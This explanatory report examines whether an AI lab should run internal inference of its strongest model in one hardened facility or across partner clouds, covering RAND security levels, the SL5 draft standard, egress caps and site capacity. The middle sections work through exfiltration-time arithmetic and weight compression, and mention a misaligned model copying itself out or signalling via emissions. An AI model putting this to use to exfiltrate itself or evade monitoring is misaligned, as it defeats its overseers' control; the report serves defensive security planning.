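# Where an AI Lab Runs Its Strongest Model for Its Own Research: One Secured Facility or Partner Clouds

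## What internal inference is and who runs the machines

Labs that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to their models and also use them heavily in their own research and engineering. Their staff often use a model weeks before the public can, and sometimes use models the public never gets. Every group of chips that runs a model holds a full copy of it, so anyone who steals that copy has the model. A lab therefore has to choose where to run its internal copies. It can keep them in one heavily secured facility, most naturally the one where it trains its models, or spread them over data centers that belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies.

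### Weights, inference and replicas

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training data well. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, estimated that the weights of leading models took up terabytes of storage.

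Weights attract thieves because stealing them avoids the cost of training a model. RAND cited a training cost of nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, a model now long out of date. To run a stolen model, the thief needs only its architecture and enough computing power. RAND thought the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, was harder to keep secret than the weights and could perhaps be worked out from them. It priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief can also strip out the lab's safety training, as Lisa Thiergart pointed out in *Security* (2025). She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works on protecting AI labs against hostile states.

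Inference means running a trained model to produce output. For each token, the chips multiply numbers that represent the text so far by the model's weights, layer after layer. The weights have to sit in memory right beside the chips, because fetching them from a distant store for every token would be too slow. A large model does not fit on one chip. For example, a hypothetical but realistic model with two trillion weights at one byte each takes up two terabytes. If each accelerator (a chip built for AI computation) has 200 gigabytes of memory, the lab needs at least ten. In practice it needs more, because the same memory also holds working data for every conversation in progress.

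A replica is a group of chips that holds one complete copy of the weights and works together to answer requests. Each replica can serve many requests at once, but its capacity is limited, so the lab starts more replicas when demand grows, each with its own complete copy of the weights.

A lab can encrypt the weights on disk and on the network, but the chips do arithmetic on the unencrypted numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow for models of this size. So while a replica runs, its weights are on its chips in readable form. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from the task force, calls for tamper protection around the parts of the accelerator where data is unencrypted during computation. Some chips also have features, called confidential computing, that are meant to keep even the machine's operator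 from reading that memory.

### Using a model before anyone else does

Internal inference is inference for the lab's own staff and AI agents rather than for customers. The word "internal" refers to the users, not to where the chips are. An engineer in San Francisco can use a copy of the model running several states away, in a data center the lab does not own. The engineer's computer does not need to hold the weights, although Thiergart remarked in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their laptops.

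Axios, for example, reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) that Anthropic had a model apparently stronger than its best public one, that staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that the company had no plans to release it. In agentic work, the model carries out a task over many steps. An engineer might ask an agent to make a piece of training code faster. The agent reads the code, writes a change, runs the tests, starts a small experiment, looks at the result and tries again, perhaps for hours. At every step, it sends text to a replica and gets text back. One engineer can run several agents at once.

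Model 2 seems to be especially good at this work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cited two figures from the company's own account. On a general capability index, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time, which Mowshowitz equated to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guessed that Anthropic had left out general skills that an in-house research model does not need.

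*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) counts a model as internally deployed whether it stays inside the company permanently, as Model 2 may, or only temporarily. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was kept inside temporarily. According to a commenter on the forum thread *joanv's shortform*, Anthropic opened it to agentic use inside the company on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model is dated April 7, six weeks later. Even then, only selected customers had access, while Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its staff were already using the model heavily.

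Labs also keep more unusual models in-house. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists "helpful-only" models and "model organisms". Helpful-only models, which are used for safety testing, lack the usual safeguards, so a thief would have none to remove. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior.

### Why internal use has become so valuable

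The SL5 draft standard is about defending a lab against the strongest attackers, and Thiergart and colleagues say its primary use case is "an AI lab approaching fully automated AI R&D". They argue that once models can do AI research, a lab gains more from using its best model to develop the next one than from renting it out, and a foreign state has strong reasons to steal the model or sabotage the work.

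Labs have already automated part of their research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can be given a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced researcher several days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and the heaviest users among its researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day for their coding agents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production software. Anthropic judged at that time that AI help had made its research significantly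 faster, though not yet twice as fast.

Where these replicas run also matters because labs may not release their strongest models. Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked AI researchers what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, a small sample, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One participant expected labs to train a large model, hold it back because it is expensive to serve and rivals could learn from its outputs, and sell smaller models trained to imitate it. If that participant is right, a lab's strongest weights will exist only in training runs, storage and internal replicas, so where the lab runs internal inference will largely determine how exposed those weights are.

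*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal systems tend to have more access to a company's sensitive data and infrastructure than a customer's system would. Thiergart and colleagues accordingly treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, as a kind of insider that may try to copy itself out.

### Building, chips, control plane, keys

A running replica depends on four things, which can belong to different companies. The first is the building, including its doors, guards and power supply. The second is the chips, whose owner repairs them and decides what happens to broken ones. The third is the control plane, the software and administrator accounts that start machines, load programs onto them and update them. Whoever runs the control plane can in principle put new software on a machine that holds weights. The fourth is the set of cryptographic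 keys that unlock the stored weights.

The usual division runs as follows, though contracts vary and companies publish few of them.

| Where the replica runs | Building | Chips | Control plane | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own site | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Leased single-tenant facility | Landlord | Usually the lab, sometimes a leasing company | Lab | Lab |
| Dedicated campus run by a cloud company | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company | Cloud company, perhaps with parts handed to the lab | Lab or cloud company, by contract |
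| Ordinary cloud region | Cloud company or its landlord | Cloud company, which serves many customers there | Cloud company | Often the cloud company's key service, under the customer's settings |

The safety of weights stored on a disk depends almost entirely on who holds the encryption keys, but the keys matter much less while the model is running, because the lab has already decrypted the weights to run it. Their safety then depends on who can physically reach the chips and who can change the software around them. A lab that runs its model on a cloud company's campus relies on that company to control both kinds of access, even if the lab keeps its own keys.

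A lab's training facility and its partner's cloud are often the same place. Most labs train on rented machines, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done much of their training in data centers that other companies own and run. Google is the clear exception because it is also a cloud company. If a lab trains on a dedicated campus run by a partner, keeping internal inference where it trains means keeping it with that partner. Moving it to an ordinary cloud region, even one run by the same company, adds a site, a larger staff and other customers nearby. So the choice between one site and many is partly separate from the choice between owning and renting.

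### What "secure" means: RAND's five levels

A building is secure only against particular attackers, so RAND defines each level of its security scale, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system should be able to stop. RAND developed the scale after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and people who attack at random |
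| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort | Skilled individual hackers, and strong groups when the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
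| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations to which such a state gives its best people and tools |

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for SL4. It wrote that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that an SL5 system could only plausibly be claimed to thwart most of the operations it faces. This caution fits the scale of an SL5 attack, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

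In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 in 2026 and argued that stronger protection should begin with internally deployed models.

The choice of site depends a good deal on the security level. At SL1, RAND counted using a modern cloud provider as a gain in security, because the provider's standard protections are better than what a small organization would build for itself. Preferring the lab's own hardened site makes sense only at a higher level, against attackers who can recruit an employee, tamper with hardware or get into the building.

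### The argument for a single site

RAND's list of routes to theft includes taking the weights from an extra, less secure copy, which an attacker can do however well a lab guards its main system. RAND therefore advised labs, from SL2 upward, to gather all copies onto a limited number of closely watched systems. Internal inference makes this harder because it multiplies copies. Proponents of a single site try to solve this problem by keeping all the copies inside one strong perimeter.

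That case needs every one of its steps. A lab whose secured site is full has to run the overflow somewhere else, however little it trusts the hosts. And a lab that could run weights on machines whose owners were truly unable to read them would have much less reason to care whose machines they were. Set out in order, the argument is:

1. A lab can harden one site well enough to stop the attackers it worries about.
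2. That site has room for the lab's internal inference alongside its training.
3. Partner clouds protect weights less well than the hardened site does.
4. No technical measure, such as confidential computing, closes that gap.
5. Each added site raises the risk of theft by a material amount.

Therefore, internal inference belongs in the hardened site.

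## What a hardened site requires and what may leave it

No public evidence shows a lab running a site that could stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. Testing the first premise therefore means looking mostly at designs, and two are detailed enough to be useful. The SL5 draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, covers a lab's whole research network. A RAND design from August 2026 covers a data center that only runs finished models.

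Ordinary security standards fit AI labs badly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed the most widely used standards and found that none were designed for AI training. They usually assume, for example, that a company can inspect traffic at a few points inside its network, but the links between accelerators have no such points. Labs and data center operators either treat their sites as ordinary data centers or improvise. NIST, the American standards agency, was still at the drafting stage in July 2026, when it released its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) for comment. Thiergart and colleagues wrote additions to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, an approach the foundation also recommends.

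### The SL5 network and its weight enclaves

The draft begins with an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to the outside world. The lab uses this "SL5 network" to develop and train its models and to run them for its own staff. The network can cover several sites, such as a data center in one state and an office in San Francisco, with encrypted links between them, but each site has to meet the full standard.

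The SL5 network contains one or more weight enclaves, which are smaller, isolated networks for the machines that handle the weights of protected models. Training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and interpretability research (studying the numbers inside a model to learn how it works) happen there. Anything that doesn't need those weights stays outside the enclaves, including weaker models that the lab worries less about losing.

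Nothing runs in an enclave until the lab has tested it and signed it cryptographically, and the accelerators check the signature themselves. This rules out interactive coding, in which a researcher runs a few lines and looks at the result before writing more. A lot of research happens that way, so Thiergart and colleagues allow looser rules in the rest of the SL5 network, where AI agents can write and run experiments without full human review, on confined machines with few privileges.

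An engineer might use an agent to make training code faster. Under the draft, the engineer sits in a secured office and the program that drives the agent runs on the SL5 network. The program sends text into the enclave, a replica sends text back, and the tests run on a confined machine outside. This engineer would hardly notice the enclave, but a colleague who studies the model's internals would notice it constantly, because each new measurement requires code that accesses the weights.

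Both would notice the air gap, because their agents could not search the live web or download software packages. Outside data must stay in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect content that a skilled attacker has planted to mislead a model.

A lab can find out early how much these requirements would disrupt its work. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post addressed to labs' heads of security, proposes some cheap preparations, including recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and laying extra network cables long before anyone plugs them in.

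### Rooms and people

All equipment on the SL5 network must be in "red zones", which follow American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors that keep anyone from slipping in behind them.

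Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can sometimes reveal what it is processing. The rooms therefore need shielding, and the racks in an enclave that process protected models also need their own shielded cabinets. The specified shielding cuts a signal by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, over a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues give a second reason for the cabinets: an advanced model might learn to send messages out by varying its machine's emissions.

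Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter a red zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. A chip maker's repair technician would have an escort throughout. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights.

These clearances are private, however. A lab can ask its staff to fill in a form modeled on the government's, but it can check the answers only against sources a private company may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any company can vet people well enough without government help. That doubt is a bigger problem for the first premise than the construction work is, because builders have experience with shielded rooms, while an SL5 attacker can spend years getting people hired.

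### One building for each enclave

Each weight enclave must fit within a single building. A lab may have several enclaves in different places but may not connect them directly by network. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that anyone can secure a long-distance line against a leading state. The draft also sets a hardware limit, the egress cap, on how fast data can leave an enclave. When a transfer is too large for the cap, someone has to carry the data between buildings on encrypted drives.

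So even the most demanding public standard allows a lab to use more than one site, provided each site meets the whole standard. In some ways, that is a harder condition to meet than being limited to one site.

The rule hinders training much more than inference. Chips that train a model together exchange updates constantly, but with drives as the only channel, chips at different sites could do so perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges as a speculative possibility and admit that training across sites may be infeasible. A replica used for inference needs the weights only once, so a lab could send a two-terabyte copy to a second enclave by road and serve its staff from there until the next version is ready. The main exception is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The replicas that produce those attempts need fresh weights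 repeatedly, so they belong in the same building as the training run.

The drives also bypass the egress cap, which limits only data sent over the network. Once a drive leaves the site, the lab depends on its encryption and on the people who handle the drive.

### How far the draft is from practice

The document is version 0.1, a preliminary draft. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They cover only the measures that take years to prepare, and they leave major questions open even about those. They do not say whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Current chips have only some of the required protections, and they do not know whether accelerators with all of them will arrive in time. The draft allows a company's own security chief to certify the site, but they also ask how much that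 certification is worth.

The SL5 Task Force writes on its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice does not reach SL5, and that on the default path labs will probably automate AI research before they reach it. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research intern, which makes that order of events look even more likely.

Labs' public commitments are more modest. The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in the forum post *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, covers criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not insiders recruited by a state or state attacks that use novel methods. The first premise is believable today for the attackers the standard covers, but for a leading state's top operations it depends on construction that has barely started. Arguments for a single site that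 rely on SL5 therefore apply to the end of the decade.

### RAND's data center for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about SL5 than RAND's 2024 report, but only for a narrower task. It says that proven technologies are enough to build an SL5 facility now, if the facility is purpose-built and only runs trained models. It recommends that interested parties begin detailed design and prototyping, so it too is a plan rather than a report on a working site.

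The design strictly partitions the system so that an attacker who takes over one part does not automatically get the others. For instance, the part that receives users' text does not need to read the weights.

It also uses data diodes, connections that can physically carry data in only one direction. A simple one has a light source at one end of a fiber and a light sensor at the other. An intruder might get a command in through such a line but could get nothing back over it. At least one line must still lead out to carry the model's answers, and that line can also carry weights, but the lab knows exactly which line to watch.

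The remaining element is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets its specification for every possible input. RAND applies it to the protocols between partitions and to the most important components, down to their circuits. Such proofs become much harder as a system grows more complicated, which is a good reason for the design to keep features to a minimum. Engineers may also have to redo a proof when they change a verified part.

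RAND says the facility's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access constrain its general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not list daily AI research.

The fit is poor for much of that research. Researchers want to fine-tune the model, look inside it and try faster ways of running it, all of which require new software next to the weights. A new model may also need new serving software. Claude Mythos Preview stayed in-house for only about six weeks, so verification that took months would have finished after the period it was meant to protect.

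Coding agents suit a hardened site better because they exchange text with the model, and their tools can change daily outside the site while the serving software inside stays the same. A lab could plausibly run the model replicas that serve its agents in the kind of facility RAND describes, and keep experimental work on the weights in an enclave under the SL5 draft, where the software may change as long as someone tests and signs it. Whether limited connectivity would hinder the agents depends on how much text they send, which is small by data center standards.

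### Where the weights are and where the people are

A remote hardened site can hold all of a lab's internal replicas, because staff do not need to be near a model to use it. A signal can cross the United States and return in about a tenth of a second, a delay that hardly matters for an agent that works for hours. Most of the agents' experiments can run elsewhere, because they do not use the strongest model's weights.

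Ryan Greenblatt worked out an early version of this arrangement in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group. His plan has an inner data center that holds the weights, an intermediate one beside it with servers for approved researchers, and an outer one that communicates with the outside world. He limits what can flow outward at each boundary. Heavy internal users work on the intermediate servers, and for many kinds of research the data never has to leave the intermediate data center.

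Distance protects the weights much better than it protects what the researchers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind a model cannot be locked up as a single file because they are spread over code, documents, messages and people's heads. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect research secrets and model outputs as well as weights, which helps explain why they require remote offices to be red zones too. They allow the building rules to vary with the threat, so a lab that cared only about theft of the weights and keys could follow looser ones.

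An intruder in a remote office could also use the model there. Redwood Research's post rates unmonitored use as considerably less bad than theft of the weights, but still a source of huge problems. The lab can cut off an intruder's access to the model, but not that of someone who has a copy of the weights.

### How fast the weights could leave

All of this fails if the weights can leave over the same line as the text. The egress cap is meant to prevent that even when an attacker has undetected control of the machines inside the enclave. It works only if the weights are much larger than the text the lab needs to send out. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a lab needs other controls where it does not hold. They do not set a number for the cap, because the right one depends on the model's size and the attacker. Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its weights,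 according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a lab has 2 terabytes of weights and 10,000 agents at work, each writing 50 tokens a second at about 4 bytes per token. The enclave then sends out

10,000 × 50 × 4 = 2,000,000 bytes per second, or 2 MB/s.

The lab cannot set the cap lower without slowing its agents. A thief who took over the entire line could move 2 terabytes out in about 12 days. Text entering the enclave does not count toward the cap, which helps because coding agents generally read far more than they write.

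Twelve days is a short time for an attacker who may have years. Thiergart and colleagues propose reducing legitimate traffic so that the lab can lower the cap. The lab could remove the reasoning text, the long working-out that a model writes before its answer. It could also condense results inside the enclave before sending them.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's output can shrink. In their lossless method, the sender and receiver have the same small language model. The sender transmits only the extra information needed to reproduce the text exactly with that model, so predictable words take up almost no space. This reduced chat conversations to about a tenth of their size. When the researchers instead asked the large model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible and then compressed the result, the text shrank to about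 3% of its original size.

The table applies these ratios to the example, on the assumption that four-fifths of what the agents write is reasoning text.

| What leaves the enclave | Rate | Time for 2 TB to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agents write | 2 MB/s | 12 days |
| Answers only, without reasoning text | 0.4 MB/s | 58 days |
| Answers only, compressed without loss to 10% | 0.04 MB/s | 19 months |
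| Answers only, rewritten briefly and compressed to 3% | 0.012 MB/s | 5 years |

The five-year figure is too optimistic for coding agents, because tests need the exact code rather than a summary. Running the tests inside the enclave would avoid sending the code out, but it would break the rule that only signed code may run there. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only a high-level plan and having a weaker model outside write the code.

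Lossy compression of a model's output sacrifices some of the model's ability. Rinberg and colleagues tried an extreme version, in which a small model could ask a large one ten yes-or-no questions. Of the problems that it had failed and a larger model had solved, the small model then solved 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. It often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so extra reasoning, rather than the large model's help, produced much of the gain. For a lab that wants the exact code its best model writes, lossless compression is the realistic choice, though code may compress differently from chat.

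Removing the reasoning text also has a drawback, because people who look for signs of misbehavior in a model often want to read it. Greenblatt proposes keeping that text inside the site, where another AI would check it and send suspicious cases out for further review.

A thief can also compress the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate from tests on fairly small models that weights could be made 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss. That would cut the 12 days to less than one and the 19 months to between 6 and 36 days. A lab therefore has to base its cap on the smallest copy worth stealing, not the size of the file on its own disks.

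These times assume that the thief uses the whole line, but then every agent in the lab would stop getting answers and somebody would notice. The thief has to choose between going fast and staying hidden, so Rinberg's post about the compression work, *text compression can help secure model weights*, presents the cap as a way to buy time for detection. A commenter there adds that much depends on spare capacity, because a lab has to set its cap above average traffic to handle busy periods. If the cap in the example were 3 MB/s, a thief could use the spare 1 MB/s to take all 2 terabytes in 23 days while every agent worked normally.

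A cap protects public services less because they send out so much text. Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's weights are also about a terabyte, so a cap alone would delay a thief by a day. The 10,000 agents in the example write about a sixth of a terabyte a day. A cap can therefore protect a model used only by the lab's staff considerably better than one that also serves the public, which is a good reason to give internal replicas their own enclave. Greenblatt, who says he is no security expert, gave upload limits a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically and a 60% chance of being at least a useful defense.

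The advantage shrinks as a lab automates more of its research. With 100,000 agents and no compression, the time needed to steal the weights falls from 12 days to 28 hours. Spreading the agents over several enclaves makes theft slower. With ten enclaves of 1,000 agents each, the lab could cap each enclave at 0.2 MB/s, and the weights would take 116 days to leave any one of them. A thief inside all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 12 days, but would have to break into ten hardened buildings. However, having ten enclaves also gives more targets to a patient attacker, who needs to break into only one.

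## How much internal use one site can carry

A lab that wants all its internal replicas at one site has to run them alongside its training runs. Whether there is room depends on how many chips the site has, how many of those can be spared from training, and how much text each replica can generate. The largest sites are visible from space, so their size is fairly well known. Labs publish much less about the other two factors, so estimates of those rest partly on assumptions.

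### From megawatts to agents

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It usually measures size by IT power, the electricity that a site's computing hardware can draw. Cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50%.

Power limits the number of accelerators a site can run. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), one 103-megawatt building on OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, holds about 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. That comes to about 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network, so a site with 100,000 such chips needs about 200 megawatts.

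Suppose a lab has a site of that size and reserves a fifth of it for internal inference. Each replica takes up 72 accelerators and writes 20,000 tokens a second in total, and each agent needs 100 tokens a second, twice the rate in the egress example. These figures are illustrative. The site can then serve about 55,000 agents at once:

100,000 × 20% = 20,000 accelerators

20,000 ÷ 72 = 277 replicas, rounded down

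277 × 20,000 = 5.54 million tokens per second

5.54 million ÷ 100 = about 55,000 agents

In a lab with 5,000 employees, that would be eleven agents for each of them, writing day and night.

The calculation only multiplies and divides, so doubling any one input doubles or halves the result. The input with the widest plausible range therefore affects the result most. The table changes one input at a time, over ranges that are rough guesses.

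| Assumption | Example | Range tried | Agents served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators on the site | 100,000 | 50,000 to 400,000 | 28,000 to 222,000 |
| Share reserved for internal inference | 20% | 5% to 50% | 14,000 to 139,000 |
| Accelerators per replica, with the same output | 72 | 144 to 36 | 28,000 to 111,000 |
| Tokens per second from each replica | 20,000 | 6,000 to 120,000 | 17,000 to 332,000 |
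| Tokens per second for each agent | 100 | 200 to 25 | 28,000 to 222,000 |

A replica's output matters most, and it varies so much mainly because of memory. If each accelerator has 200 gigabytes, 72 of them have 14.4 terabytes. Weights of 2 terabytes leave 12.4 terabytes for the agents' working data, which grows with the amount of text each agent has in view. An agent in the middle of a long task might need 62 gigabytes, which leaves room for 200 agents. At 100 tokens a second each, they produce the 20,000 tokens a second in the example. If each agent needs only 10 gigabytes, 1,240 fit and the replica produces about 120,000 tokens a second, provided its chips can calculate that fast. If each agent needs 200 gigabytes, only 62 fit.

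The number of accelerators per replica matters less than it appears from the table, because a larger replica normally generates more tokens too. The important figure is output per accelerator, which is about 278 tokens a second in the example.

Better software can therefore add as much capacity as a new building. In one technique, speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that this could double the speed of inference with large models at no extra cost. Chips are also getting better at inference. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the capacity of AI chips for agentic inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

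### The largest sites in late 2026

The biggest real sites are several times larger than the one in the example. Epoch AI ranked these five highest at the end of November 2026. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that could do the same amount of arithmetic.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Main users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
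|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

These figures are estimates, and according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The operators' statements fit the estimates reasonably well. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around the start of November. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) cites the head of Amazon's cloud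 business, who said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running at the New Carlisle campus. The campus had seven working buildings then and now has eighteen. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which describes two clusters of 110,000 Nvidia chips and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Cleanview, which tracks power supplies for data centers, puts the total at roughly 550,000.

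If all eight buildings at Abilene resemble the first, the campus has about 400,000 accelerators. A fifth of them would serve 222,000 agents under the example's assumptions. But the SL5 draft confines each weight enclave to one building, so building size matters too. One Abilene building used only for internal inference would hold 694 replicas and serve about 139,000 agents. Buildings elsewhere can be much larger. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts in August, apparently in two buildings.

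A site's share of the lab's whole fleet says more about whether it can take on the lab's internal work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each leading lab was using in December 2025. Set against Epoch's records of single sites from the same month, the estimates give very different shares:

| Lab | Whole fleet (H100-equivalents) | One large site | Site's share of the fleet |
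|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle, 471,000 | 40% |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Abilene, 255,000 | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | New Albany, Ohio, 210,000 | 13% |

The fleet estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be from about 1 million to 2.5 million. Still, Anthropic clearly had much more of its computing in one place than the other two. Google spreads its chips over many medium-sized sites, and Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry. A lab that trains this way has no single training site where it could put its internal replicas.

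### How labs divide their compute

Labs and the press usually divide computing costs into R&D and serving customers. Internal inference presumably falls under R&D, where it is mixed with training runs and experiments.

Epoch AI estimated from reports in The Information and The New York Times that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research computing and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. By 2025 the split between research and inference was roughly even, according to Epoch AI.

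Epoch AI used a reported figure of $4.1 billion for Anthropic's research spending in 2025. It estimated inference spending, at about $2.7 billion, from the company's revenue and profit margin, one of which was a late-year projection. Better evidence came in October 2026 with Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers.

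So research takes half or more of the computing at both labs, but training is only part of that research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used evidence from MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs that had recently gone public, to show that the run that produces a named model uses a minority of research computing. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, models that the lab never releases, and synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for other models to learn from. Making synthetic data is inference, though a lab doesn't always need its strongest model for it.

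The closest thing to a figure for internal use comes from Anthropic, which proposed in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that labs publish how they allocate computing. The company gave its own numbers for one week in July, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that AI-driven research and development accounted for about 12% of its research computing. If research takes about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing, that is 8% of the company's total. New Carlisle had 40% of the total in December, so all AI-driven research and development would have filled about a fifth of that site, the same share as in the worked example. At Abilene, 8% of OpenAI's computing would have filled more than half the campus.

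However, AI-driven research may include the experiments that agents start as well as the text they write, and experiments often take far more computing. A second figure from Anthropic helps separate the two. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same release, reports that the company analyzed over a billion agent decisions from August, or about 370 a second. If agents write 1,000 tokens for each decision, they produce 370,000 tokens a second. Nineteen of the example's replicas could keep up with that, using fewer than 1,400 accelerators. By contrast, 8% of Anthropic's fleet in December was equivalent to about 38,000 chips of the kind at Abilene.

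Rounding can't explain the gap. Even at 10,000 tokens per decision, the agents would need only 187 replicas, or about 13,500 accelerators. Perhaps the billion decisions were only part of the agents' activity, or Anthropic's replicas generate far fewer tokens than the example assumes. The calculation also leaves out processing input, which takes considerable compute for coding agents. But a likely explanation is that most of the 12% goes to experiments. If so, the part that has to stay in the hardened site may be quite small.

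### Why a large site still fills up

A chip that serves an engineer's agent cannot train the next model at the same time. If training slows in proportion to the chips it loses, a run that takes 100 days on the full site takes 125 days on four-fifths of it. For a lab in a close race, 25 days is a long delay, and someone inside the company will always want those chips back. Training does not slow down if the lab instead gets that 20% by moving customer traffic off the site.

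Reinforcement learning makes the competition worse because it is largely inference. The model has to generate attempts at tasks, which can take most of the computing when the tasks are long. The replicas that generate these attempts belong beside the training run, so if space ran short, the replicas that serve staff would have to move to another building on the campus.

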